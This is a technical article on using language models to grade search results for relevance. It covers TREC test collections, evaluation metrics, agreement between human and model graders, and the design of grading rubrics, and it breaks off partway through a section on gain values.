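# Using a language model to judge the quality of search rankings

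## How search rankings are scored, and where a model replaces the human assessor

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding documents in large collections. A retrieval system, such as a web search engine, takes a query and returns a list of documents, best match first. To compare two systems, researchers need to know how well the documents in each system's results answer the queries. Since the 1960s, they have mostly had people read and grade the documents. Large language models can now do the grading. An engineer writes a prompt containing the query, the text of a document and instructions, and the model returns a grade. A language model used this way is called a model judge.

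The model judge replaces the human assessor in one step of a much older procedure, and most disputes about how well it works depend on the other steps.

### Test collections and pooling

Researchers compare retrieval systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of information needs, and a record of which documents meet which needs. The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US standards institute NIST has run every year since the early 1990s. TREC calls each information need a "topic", and its older topics describe the need in detail. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the query "hubble telescope achievements". The topic description explains that the searcher wants scientific achievements, so a page only about the telescope's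 shortcomings and repairs does not count. Many newer collections provide only the query, without a description of the need.

A relevance grade is a number showing how well a document answers a query. In the early years of TREC, assessors chose between relevant and not relevant. The 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which supplies much of the test data in current research, uses four grades: perfectly relevant (3), highly relevant (2), related (1) and non-relevant (0).

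The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes some 26 million pairs of topic and document, too many for people to judge. TREC instead uses pooling, and *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how this worked for TREC-8. Research groups submitted 129 runs, a run being the ranked lists that one system returns for all the topics. For each topic, the organisers merged the top 100 documents from 71 of those runs and removed duplicates to form a pool of between 1,046 and 2,992 documents. Assessors judged every document in the pools, 86,830 in total, or about a third of one percent of the possible pairs. Every other document is called an unjudged document and by convention counts as not relevant.

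That convention could underrate a new system that finds good documents no earlier system found. Voorhees and colleagues tested this by making new pools from five new runs, three of them from neural models of a kind that did not exist in 1999, and 52 old runs that had never contributed to a pool. Assessors read the 3,842 documents that had no judgment yet and found 158 relevant ones. Adding these to the existing judgments barely changed the order of the 134 runs. However, TREC-8 is a favourable case because it had deep pools and a large budget for assessors. A much larger collection would need a much larger budget to be as reliable.

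### Precision, recall and NDCG

With the grades in hand, the rest is arithmetic. Precision and recall need a yes or no for each document, so on a graded scale the experimenter first picks the lowest grade that counts as relevant. For the first *k* documents in a list,

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{relevant documents in the top } k}{k}$$

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant documents in the top } k}{\text{all known relevant documents for the query}}$$

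Suppose a system returns five documents, which the assessor has graded 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, and misses the only other document in the collection, which has grade 2. If grades of 2 and above count as relevant, two of the five returned documents are relevant, so precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40. The collection has three relevant documents, so recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67.

Neither number changes if the system moves its best document from first place to fifth, and a searcher would certainly notice that. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) takes account of position. It adds up the grades after dividing each by a discount that grows slowly down the list. With *g<sub>i</sub>* for the grade of the document at position *i*,

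$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A query with many good documents allows a higher DCG than a query with few, so the raw sums are hard to compare. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) removes this difference by dividing the DCG of the system's list by the DCG of the best possible list, the one with all the graded documents in descending order:

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the ideal order}}$$

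The ideal order in the example includes the missed document and runs 3, 2, 2, 1, 0.

| Position | Discount | System's grade | Contribution | Ideal grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3 | 3.000 | 3 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.262 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 1 | 0.431 | 1 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Sum | | | 4.431 | | 5.693 |

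NDCG at 5 is therefore 4.431/5.693, or 0.78. Sorting the same five documents perfectly would have raised the score to 0.84. The system loses the remaining 0.16 because it never found the sixth document. This formula uses the grades as gains. Another common version uses gains that grow exponentially with the grade, which gives different scores for the same list.

Each of these measures scores a system on one query. The system's overall score is the mean over all queries in the collection, 50 in TREC-8 and 43 in the 2019 Deep Learning track. A system with an NDCG of 0.78 on one query and 0.50 on another has an overall score of 0.64. Experimenters usually want these means in order to rank systems, and care much less whether the best system scored 0.64 or 0.61.

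### Agreement on labels and agreement on the order of systems

A second judge, human or machine, can differ from the first in the grades it gives or in how those grades rank the search systems. Researchers measure these two differences separately.

Cohen's kappa is for grades. It compares the share of documents on which two judges agree, *P<sub>o</sub>*, with the share on which they would agree by chance, *P<sub>e</sub>*:

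$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. *Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 textbook from Cambridge University Press, has a worked example with 400 documents. Two judges both call 300 of them relevant and 70 not relevant, so they agree on 92.5 percent. The first judge says "relevant" 80 percent of the time and the second 77.5 percent. Two people who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.80 × 0.775 + 0.20 × 0.225, or 66.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.665)/(1 − 0.665), or about 0.78, which suggests weaker agreement than the 92.5 percent figure does. Plain kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a four-grade scale a 3 against a 2 counts the same as a 3 against a 0.

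The adjectives used to describe kappa values are best ignored, because sources apply them differently. The textbook calls values from 0.67 to 0.8 "fair" and treats anything lower as a dubious basis for evaluation. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, call 0.26 "fair" and 0.52 "moderate".

Kendall's tau is for the order of systems. Take every pair of systems and check whether the two sets of grades put them in the same order. With *C* pairs in the same order, *D* pairs in opposite order and *n* systems,

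$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If one set of grades ranks four systems A, B, C, D and the other ranks them A, C, B, D, the two orders agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. As Voorhees and colleagues point out, tau changes in large steps when there are few systems. It also falls when two systems with nearly equal scores trade places, even though the swap may not matter in practice.

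A model judge can agree with a human assessor on most labels and still rank two systems in a different order. For example, systems A and B each return ten documents, with no overlap. The human assessor finds six relevant documents in A's list and four in B's, so A wins on precision, 0.6 to 0.4. One model judge is too strict and rejects half of the relevant documents in each list. Its labels differ from the human's on five of the twenty documents, giving a kappa of 0.5, but A still wins, 0.3 to 0.2. A second model judge differs on only three labels, all for non-relevant documents from B that it marks as relevant. Its kappa is higher, 0.7, but B now wins, 0.7 to 0.6. Choosing a judge by kappa alone would therefore select the one that reverses the ranking. The strict judge preserves the order because it rejects the same proportion of relevant documents from each list, while the second judge's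 errors all favor B.

### What human grading costs, and how far assessors disagree

Grading for a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. NIST also has to train and monitor them and write the software they use. Faggioli and colleagues estimate that the TREC-8 judgments took more than 700 hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. That is a modest expense for a collection that researchers have used for over two decades, but much less so for a company that changes its search engine every week and needs fresh grades in dozens of languages. Time was the limiting factor for TREC-COVID, a search evaluation on pandemic research, according to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), and the organisers planned for about 100 judgments per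 topic per week.

The grades that assessors are paid to produce are less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers regrade the 2019 Deep Learning collection. Two researchers graded each query, using the original grade descriptions but without seeing the original grades. Their kappas appear below, beside older figures that Thomas and colleagues gathered.

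| Who graded again | Scale | Kappa | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second group of trained assessors, early TREC documents | 2 grades | 0.52 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Workers in a controlled laboratory, 120 TREC documents | not stated | 0.58 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Crowd workers, the same 120 documents | not stated | 0.24 to 0.52 | Thomas and colleagues |
| New annotators against the original 2019 assessors | 2 grades | 0.28 to 0.31 | Parry and colleagues |
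| New annotators against the original 2019 assessors | 4 grades | 0.11 to 0.19 | Parry and colleagues |
| New annotators against each other | 4 grades | 0.19 to 0.27 | Parry and colleagues |

All of these fall below the range of 0.67 to 0.8 that *Assessing relevance* describes as normal for TREC. Individual assessors are also inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52 percent of the time.

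Carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement. The 2019 collection has no written descriptions of what searchers wanted, so each annotator had to guess. Two annotators interpreted "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder) in different but reasonable ways. One imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical training who needed only the link between the two conditions, and rejected nearly every document. When Parry and colleagues gave annotators a fixed account of the need for three of the queries, agreement still varied widely between queries, and they concluded that ambiguous query wording is the main source of disagreement.

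The order in which systems rank stays mostly the same even when labels are this unstable. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, scored the same systems with different assessors' judgments and found very high correlations between the resulting orders. The design included three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, according to slides from NIST. Parry and colleagues repeated the comparison and got a tau of 0.88 to 0.90, even though their kappas were much lower. Assessors tend to disagree about borderline documents, and a disagreement that helps a system on one query is likely to hurt it on another, so much of the noise cancels when scores are averaged across queries.

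Differences between assessors do not always cancel out. In the new grading, some systems built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o fell significantly in the order, while most older systems kept their places. Parry and colleagues also ranked documents by their annotators' grades and scored those rankings against the original judgments, as they would a search engine's. The best of these human rankings reached an NDCG at 10 of 0.81. The leading automatic systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this collection, so a further gain there may reflect a closer fit to one assessor's taste rather than better search.

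The more important limit for a model judge is that averaging removes random disagreements but not an error that every label shares. Thomas and colleagues give the example of assessors who fail to recognise that a searcher only wants to reach a particular website. Their grades never reward a system for returning that site, and buying more grades from the same people cannot help. A TREC track spreads its topics over several assessors, each with their own quirks, but a model judge grades every document for every query, so any systematic fault it has affects the whole evaluation. The stability that Voorhees found among human assessors therefore cannot be assumed for models, and researchers have had to test it afresh.

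### How model judges arrived

Researchers tried to do without assessors before language models existed. In 2001, Soboroff and two co-authors picked documents at random from TREC pools, declared them relevant, and scored the systems on that basis. Soboroff recalls that the best systems looked like the worst. Later researchers attributed this to the random picks favouring documents that many systems had retrieved, whereas the best systems stood out by finding documents the others missed.

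Language models could read the documents, and they changed practice quickly. Since late 2022, Microsoft's search engine Bing has used them alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline metrics, which are computed from stored labels rather than live users. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft later reported that the model's labels matched real searchers' preferences better than crowd workers' labels did. Academic work followed within months. MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023), in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, used models to fill in missing grades in a collection with only one human judgment per query. In January and February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues ran pilot tests in which GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, regraded the whole pool of the 2021 Deep Learning track. The 10,828 judgments cost $111.90, or about one cent each, compared with 25 cents per human judgment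 in an earlier project of similar scope. Their paper described a spectrum from purely human to fully automatic grading and argued both for and against full automation.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model should replace the human assessor. Soboroff objected in 2024 that no system can score higher than the answer key, so a search engine that outperformed the model judge would lose marks for its improvements. NIST, where he works, continued to collect evidence. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems write answers from the documents they retrieve, released several kinds of judgments, listed in NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025). Some came from assessors working alone, some from assessors who saw only documents that had passed UMBRELA, and some from UMBRELA alone. UMBRELA is an open-source model judge that reproduces Bing's published prompting method.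 A year later, the track made automatic grading a separate task. Five groups submitted 36 sets of judgments, and the best of them reached agreement fractions of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

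## Writing a rubric for grading one result

A rubric is the part of the prompt that defines the grades. Human assessors can attend a briefing and ask about unclear definitions, but a model has only the prompt, so anything the rubric leaves undefined depends on the model's interpretation. UMBRELA, the judge that TREC used in 2024, is a good first example because its full prompt is public and only about 200 words long.

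### The UMBRELA prompt, part by part

There are two versions of the prompt. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) contains the first, and *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) contains the one used at TREC later that year. Both teams used GPT-4o.

The prompt begins with the grading scale. In the TREC version, a passage gets grade 0 if it "has nothing to do with the query" and grade 1 if it seems related but contains no part of an answer. Grades 2 and 3 both require "a partial or complete answer", but at grade 2 the answer may be unclear or buried in other material, while at grade 3 the passage is "dedicated to the query". NIST's assessors used nearly the same four sentences. If their scale had been different, the judge's grades would have differed from theirs even if it had read every passage correctly.

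The difference between a 2 and a 3 is how focused the passage is, not how complete its answer is. A short passage that gives half an answer and nothing else can get a 3, while a full answer in the middle of a long article gets a 2. In the first version of the prompt, grade 3 instead required "the exact answer". That version also had an extra instruction that defined the grades a second time, by topic, with a 3 for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic". The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the query is "when was the Eiffel Tower last painted" and the passage describes how the painters work but gives no date. The passage gets a 1 under the scale but a 3 under the extra instruction. The TREC version has no such instruction.

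With the first version, GPT-4o matched the human grade for about 75 percent of the documents that people graded 0, 50 percent of the 1s, 30 percent of the 2s and 45 percent of the 3s. Grade 2 has the vaguest description and the lowest agreement. The wording may not be the only cause, since human assessors also disagree most about borderline documents.

The query and the passage come after the scale. The prompt has no place to say who is searching or why. This is easy to miss because Upadhyay and colleagues call their method "DNA" prompting, after the best template in the Bing experiments, where the letters stood for description, narrative and aspects. The description and narrative were extra paragraphs about the searcher's need. The Deep Learning queries don't have these paragraphs, so UMBRELA kept only the aspects.

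The aspects appear as a list of steps. First, the judge considers "the underlying intent of the search", which should stop it from rewarding a passage merely for sharing words with the query. For a query in the 2019 data about the daily life of Thai people, the human assessor gave a grade of 3 to a passage explaining the colours of the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model. Second, the judge measures how well the content matches a likely intent. Third, it measures "how trustworthy the passage is", which *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) explains as a way to include the source's reliability in the grade.

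The trust step is the weakest part of the prompt. It doesn't define trustworthiness, and the judge gets only the text, without a site name, author or date. The human scale did not mention trust. If the judge marked down an unreliable passage that answered the query, the lower grade would count as a mistake in a comparison with the human labels.

Finally, the judge weighs the aspects and returns one whole number, with no reasoning, in a fixed format that a script can read. GPT-4o does not reason before it answers, so it never writes down separate scores for match and trust. A grade of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the passage was a poor match or looked unreliable.

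### Which parts of the prompt helped in the Bing experiments

The template that UMBRELA imitates did make the model write those scores, which may have mattered a great deal. Thomas and colleagues built 32 templates by switching five optional features on and off. They used an in-house version of GPT-4 to run each template on 3,000 query-document pairs from TREC-Robust, a 2004 collection of topics with written descriptions and narratives. The results are from 2023 and cover only that model, which is now several generations old. The table shows how much each feature changed kappa on average, with grades 1 and 2 on a 0 to 2 scale counted as relevant.

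| Feature | What it adds to the prompt | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects | Separate scores for match and trust, next to the overall score | +0.21 |
| Narrative | An account of which documents count and which do not | +0.06 |
| Description | A sentence restating what the searcher wants | +0.01 |
| Role | A statement that the model is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Simulated judges | Scores from five imagined raters in one answer | −0.13 |

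The best template had the description, narrative and aspects, and scored a kappa of 0.64. The worst had the role statement and the simulated judges, and scored 0.20. The template with none of the five features scored 0.38.

The gain from aspects is the most dependable of these results. Sixteen pairs of templates differ only in whether they include aspects, and including them raised kappa in every pair, by 0.11 to 0.27. Why they help is less clear, because Thomas and colleagues didn't define either aspect and never tested match without trust. They suspect that working in steps helped more than the particular aspects did. If so, the benefit may depend on the model writing down the intermediate scores, which UMBRELA's output format prevents.

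The narrative helped some templates more than others. Adding it to the plain template changed kappa from 0.38 to 0.37. It raised kappa by an average of about 0.03 across the eight pairs of templates without simulated judges, and by about 0.08 across the eight pairs with them. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 already had enough information about these public topics to infer most of what the narrative contained. GPT-4 would not have that advantage with a company's internal search engine, where queries are full of project names and local abbreviations.

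These results are limited in how well they generalize, partly because the sample had 1,000 pairs for each of the three human grades, whereas about 94 percent of the judged documents in the full collection are not relevant. A judge that is slightly too generous would make many more mistakes on the full pool than on this sample. The results also depend on wording. Paraphrasing the best template moved kappa between 0.50 and 0.72, a range slightly wider than the average effect of any single template feature. Choosing a template by its measured score was still safe. In each of 1,000 trials, Thomas and colleagues picked the best template on one random half of the data, and it beat the plain template on the other half.

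### The same features on newer models

Newer studies have tested these features one or two at a time. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) reran the best Bing template on the same 3,000 pairs with eleven open models. Nine matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. The worst reached only 0.24, partly because it failed to follow the output format, and 1,515 of its outputs had errors.

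The same study has the best recent evidence on narratives. On the full three-grade scale, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56 on TREC-Robust when given the human assessors' descriptions and narratives. Keller and colleagues then replaced these with versions written by language models. Kappa fell to 0.31 when the writing model had only the query, and to 0.44 when it also had three relevant and three non-relevant documents. The drop of 0.25 may overstate the value of the human-written text, because a wrong guess about the need can mislead a judge. It does show that a newer model could not reliably infer the assessor's intention from the query alone.

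Generated narratives were more useful for the 2019 Deep Learning queries, which never had human ones.

| What gpt-oss-120b saw besides the passage | Kappa with human grades, 2019 |
|---|---|
| The query only | 0.41 |
| A description and narrative generated from the query | 0.37 |
| The same, generated from the query, one relevant and one non-relevant document | 0.46 |

Even one example of each kind helped more than elaborating on the query. Generated narratives also made judges stricter. Four open models graded 71 percent of the 2019 passages above 0 when they saw only the query, and 60 percent when they saw a full generated topic. The human assessors graded 44 percent above 0.

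The evidence for having the model write out its reasoning before grading is weaker than it was in 2023. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NormasTCU*, compared a prompt that asked only for a score with one that asked for a short justification first. They used GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 to grade 812 pairs of queries and legal documents from Brazil's federal audit court. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error changed by at most 0.02. But Sabiazinho-4 gave 290 documents a 0 with the score-only prompt and only 209 with the prompt that asked for a justification.

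Many current models can reason before they answer, but this does not necessarily bring their grades closer to human ones either. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports an average grade of 1.03 from GPT-5.1 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, against a human average of 0.79. The paper defends some of the higher grades because the model spotted relevance that the annotators had missed. Whether or not those grades are justified, experimenters should expect turning reasoning on to change what the grades mean.

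None of these studies retested the role statement or measured aspects by themselves, and all of them used models from before the summer of 2026. A narrative is therefore the feature with the best current support. An experimenter who wants to use aspects should test them on the model at hand instead of expecting another gain of 0.21.

### Splitting relevance into criteria

A more thorough version of the aspects idea gives each criterion its own prompt. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Best in Tau@LLMJudge*, split relevance into four criteria and had the model grade each from 0 to 3:

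- Exactness is how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Coverage is how much of the passage deals with the query and related topics.
- Topicality is whether the passage is about the whole query and not just one word of it.
- Contextual fit is whether the passage gives relevant background.

The model then receives a fifth prompt with the query, the passage and the four scores, and assigns a single grade. A simpler variant adds the scores up. A total of 10 to 12 becomes grade 3, 7 to 9 becomes 2, 5 or 6 becomes 1, and anything lower becomes 0.

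For the query "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?", one passage said that overcooked lobster tails turn chewy. It got 1 for exactness and 2 for each of the other criteria, and its final grade was 2, the same as the human grade. Another passage, which compared the texture of the tail, claws and knuckle, got 2 for topicality and 1 for the rest, and both the judge and the human gave it a final grade of 1. Neither passage dealt with size, and the first said more about cooking, which a single grade would not have shown.

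The method did well in LLMJudge, a 2024 challenge based on TREC data from 2023. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, its ordering of systems had a tau of 0.948 with the human ordering. Farzi and Dietz first reported this as the best result in the challenge, but a later table in their *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) shows it just behind an entry at 0.952.

Its individual grades were much worse, with a kappa of 0.18 on the four-grade scale, compared with 0.29 for the best entry on that measure. In the 2025 paper's error analysis, the judge gave a 2 to half of the pairs (2,213 out of 4,412). Human assessors had given a 2 to only 596 of these, and a 0 to 692. Many of the zeros were passages on the right subject that left out an important detail of the query. This leniency didn't disrupt the ordering of systems because it was similar across them, but the labels would make poor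 training data, and precision computed from them would be far too high.

The case for having four separate criteria is also weaker than the challenge result suggests. Farzi and Dietz tested each criterion alone. With Llama-3-8B on the LLMJudge data, topicality reached a tau of 0.955, compared with 0.952 for all four criteria together. Other criteria did better on other collections, and the full set was the most reliable choice overall. However, the scores overlap heavily. A passage that lacks exactness usually lacks coverage too, so the information from the four prompts is partly redundant. Using four prompts also made grading more than five times slower than UMBRELA with the same model.

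Small models seem to benefit most from the four criteria. With Google's small FLAN-T5-large, tau on the 2020 Deep Learning data was 0.87 with the four criteria and 0.72 with UMBRELA's prompt. With the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.93 and 0.91, respectively, and on the 2019 data UMBRELA was slightly ahead.

Adding up the scores also lets a strong result on one criterion make up for failure on another. A passage that scores 3 each for coverage, topicality and contextual fit but 0 for exactness totals 9, which becomes grade 2. On the final scale, a 2 means that the passage "has some answer", but the 0 for exactness means that it has none. Software faults can also turn into grades. The 2024 software recorded a 0 when the model's output was unreadable or a passage was too long for the machine's memory. Those cases should stay ungraded, or a system that finds long documents will lose points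 unfairly.

### Listing the questions a good document should answer

A question-based rubric is written for a single query, whereas the four criteria are the same for every query. It lists the questions a searcher would need answered, and the judge checks which of them the document answers. The grade then depends on smaller decisions that a person can verify one by one.

The 2025 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation used a rubric of this kind. Its queries were paragraphs of two or three sentences, and one of them covered the societal impact of sport, athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment, training and mindset. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, GPT-4.1 nano proposed up to ten short sub-questions for each paragraph, GPT-4.1 refined the list, and people reviewed it. The sports paragraph ended up with nine. A passage gets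 a 1 if it is on the general subject but answers none of the sub-questions, a 2 if it answers one, a 3 if it answers two or three, and a 4 if it answers four or more. The track's prompt for automatic grading adds that "mere mentions" do not count.

These boundaries are much clearer than the ones in UMBRELA, because two people can compare which questions they think a passage answered. The grade still depends on the quality of the list. The sports list has one item on societal impact and another on cultural influence, and a single paragraph could easily count for both. The models also labelled each item as "vital" or "okay", but the grade counts them equally, so a passage that covers four minor points outranks one that thoroughly answers only the most important. A document gets no credit for a useful fact that isn't on the list.

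The automatic prompt also takes one grade off for some irrelevant material and two grades off for a lot of it. A passage that fully answers one question inside a long, rambling page therefore drops from 2 to 0, the same grade as a passage about something else. This deduction does not appear in the overview's description of the human scale. The judge should use a rule like this only if the assessors used it too.

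Direct comparisons with other rubrics are scarce. Farzi and Dietz compare the four criteria with RUBRIC, a method that writes questions for each query and checks how well a passage answers them. With FLAN-T5-large, RUBRIC's tau was 0.90 on the LLMJudge data, 0.88 on the 2020 queries and 0.85 on the 2019 queries. The four criteria got 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92 on the same sets. On this evidence, neither approach is clearly better at ordering systems. Questions make more sense when an information need has several parts, and they add little when a query has a single short answer.

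### Appropriateness as a separate score

Every rubric so far could give a top grade to a page that the searcher should not use. A result is appropriate if it suits the person and the purpose, which means it is trustworthy, current, written at the right level and safe to act on. Farzi and Dietz cite older studies in which people choosing documents for themselves cared about reliability and understandability as well as topic. Farzi and Dietz left both out of their four criteria because the TREC task is about topical relevance.

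The TREC 2025 overview includes a passage that shows the effect of this omission. The passage comes from a company that sells essay-writing help, and it breaks off from discussing sport to advertise that service. It gets a 2, "relevant", because it covers the societal impact of sport. That grade is correct under the scale's rules, but a teacher looking for a source to give to students would probably disagree with it.

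UMBRELA tries to solve the problem by including trust in the single grade, with no fixed weight. Scoring relevance and appropriateness separately is better, but the experimenter then has to combine the scores, and the method matters. Suppose a parent searches for "paracetamol dose 2 year old". The judge scores three results from 0 to 3 on each criterion. The table compares averaging the two scores with capping the final grade at the appropriateness score.

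| Result | Relevance | Appropriateness | Average | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service page with doses by age | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Forum post recommending an amount that would be an overdose at this age | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Health service page on fever in toddlers, with no doses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average of 1.5 rounds to 2, so the dangerous post gets the same grade as the harmless page. Both count as relevant, although the post gives a wrong dose and the page gives none. A search engine that returned only those two would have a precision of 1 without the cap and 0 with it.

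Changing the weights does not fix this. Let *w* be the weight on appropriateness. The forum post then scores 3(1 − *w*), which rounds to 0 only if *w* is above about 0.83. At that weight, the page without doses scores 1 + 2*w*, or about 2.7, which rounds to 3. An average always lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, but an overdose is unacceptable however relevant the post is.

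With a cap, one mistaken appropriateness score can bring an excellent document down to 0, whereas an average would soften the error. To score appropriateness, the judge also needs information that a passage alone lacks, such as the site, the author and the date. Appropriateness also depends on what the searcher needs. A parent who wants to hear how other families cope with a feverish child may well prefer a forum, so the rubric cannot simply penalise forums.

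For these reasons the judge should report both scores, and a script should apply the cap. The relevance score can then be compared with labels from TREC, whose assessors were not told to consider safety or reliability. Checking the appropriateness score requires new human labels. The Bing experiments do not provide this check, because Thomas and colleagues added trust and match together and compared only the overall grade with TREC's.

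### A sample rubric with testable boundaries

The first decision is how many grades to use. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o score documents on scales of different lengths, sorted the documents by score and measured NDCG against human labels. On the 2019 Deep Learning queries, NDCG at 10 was 0.65 with two grades, 0.71 with three, 0.74 with five, 0.75 with seven and 0.74 with eleven. On Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, it fell from 0.43 with two grades to 0.36 with eleven. Longer scales help mostly by reducing ties when documents are sorted, and they do not make any single grade easier to check.

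A long scale can still have clear thresholds. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) includes a prompt that divides scores from 0 to 100 into six bands. Background material scores between 31 and 50, and a passage must directly answer part of one requested facet to score above 50. The prompt also contains the useful rule "Judge only what the passage states." Someone can check whether a passage belongs above or below 50, but the rubric gives no basis for choosing between 72 and 84.

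*TRUE* (2025) describes a way to derive the definitions from existing relevance labels. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 explains a sample of the labels, and the features that recur in its explanations become the rule for each grade. This should bring the rubric closer to how the original labelers judged, including their biases. Worked examples can also help. In *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026), Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues on Apple's App Store team used five labels with a description of each, and found that prompts worked best with graded examples and word labels instead of numbers. Even so, Apple's 30-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.38 against human judges. A model a tenth of the size reached 0.80 after training on human judgments, so some of what the judges knew was evidently hard to put into a prompt.

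The sample below uses four grades and starts with a description of what the searcher needs: "A parent wants to know how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old with a fever, and how long to wait between doses. The advice must come from a health service or a pharmacist and apply in the parent's country." This need contains two questions, one about the amount and one about the interval. The judge receives the result's text, site name and date, and returns two scores.

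| Score | Relevance, judging only what the text states | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is not about paracetamol or fever in young children | Could cause serious harm if the parent followed it |
| 1 | Is about the subject but answers neither question | Is safe, but clearly fails the requirement on source or country |
| 2 | Answers one question | Is safe, but does not show whether it meets the requirement |
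| 3 | Answers both questions | Is safe and meets the requirement |

A script takes the lower of the two scores as the final grade. If the output is missing or unreadable, the script records no grade and runs the judge again.

Each boundary can be tested by editing a document that deserves a 3 on both scores and grading it again:

- Delete the sentence on the interval between doses. Relevance should fall to 2.
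- Delete the sentence on the amount as well. Relevance should fall to 1.
- Replace the text with the same site's advice on sunburn. Relevance should fall to 0.
- Remove the site name and every mention of the publisher. Appropriateness should fall to 2, and relevance should stay at 3.
- Attribute the same text to an anonymous forum user. Appropriateness should fall to 1.
- Restore the source and multiply the dose by ten. Appropriateness should fall to 0, while relevance stays at 3 because the text still answers both questions.
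- Add three paragraphs on the history of the health service. Neither score should change, because this rubric, unlike UMBRELA's, does not penalise extra material.

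## Turning grades into precision, recall and NDCG

A script can compute precision, recall and NDCG from any set of grades, but each metric depends on assumptions about what the grades mean. Precision and recall require a cutoff on the scale that separates useful documents from useless ones. NDCG requires the numbers to measure usefulness, so that a 2 is worth a definite fraction of a 3. Recall and NDCG also need grades for good documents that the system failed to return.

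### The line between relevant and not relevant

The lowest grade that should count as relevant depends on how the rubric words each grade. For whole documents in the 2021 Deep Learning track, a grade of 1 meant that the document provided some relevant information, "which may be minimal". According to the *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025), grades 1, 2 and 3 all counted as relevant. On the track's passage scale, a 1 means that the passage is related to the query but doesn't answer it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) follows the usual rule for that scale and counts only grades 2 and 3. Both cutoffs make sense, because even a little relevant information is of some use to the searcher, while a passage that doesn't answer the query is of very little. Applying the passage cutoff to the document scale would exclude documents that partly help the searcher.

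On the paracetamol rubric, a cutoff of 2 measures how often the search engine finds a page that answers at least one of the parent's questions, and a cutoff of 3 measures how often it finds a page that is enough on its own. Either cutoff is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the scores.

Some evaluations use two cutoffs. *SAGE* (2026), which describes the evaluation of a production search system, counts a result as good if its grade is 3 or more and poor if its grade is 1 or less. A 2 is neither, so a one-grade error by the judge can't turn a good result into a poor one.

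*Dear Algo* (2026) treats the threshold as part of the measuring instrument, along with the model, prompt, rubric and scale. On this view, good agreement with people at one threshold doesn't justify using another, so an experimenter who changes the threshold has to check the judge again.

### What each grade is worth

NDCG needs a gain for each grade instead of a line between relevant and irrelevant grades. The gain is the credit a document earns for its grade before the discount for position. Linear gains use the grade itself. Exponential gains use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which turns grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 3 and 7. The table shows both sets of gains, each divided by its highest value, and an uneven mapping that Moffat (2022) gives as an example in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*.

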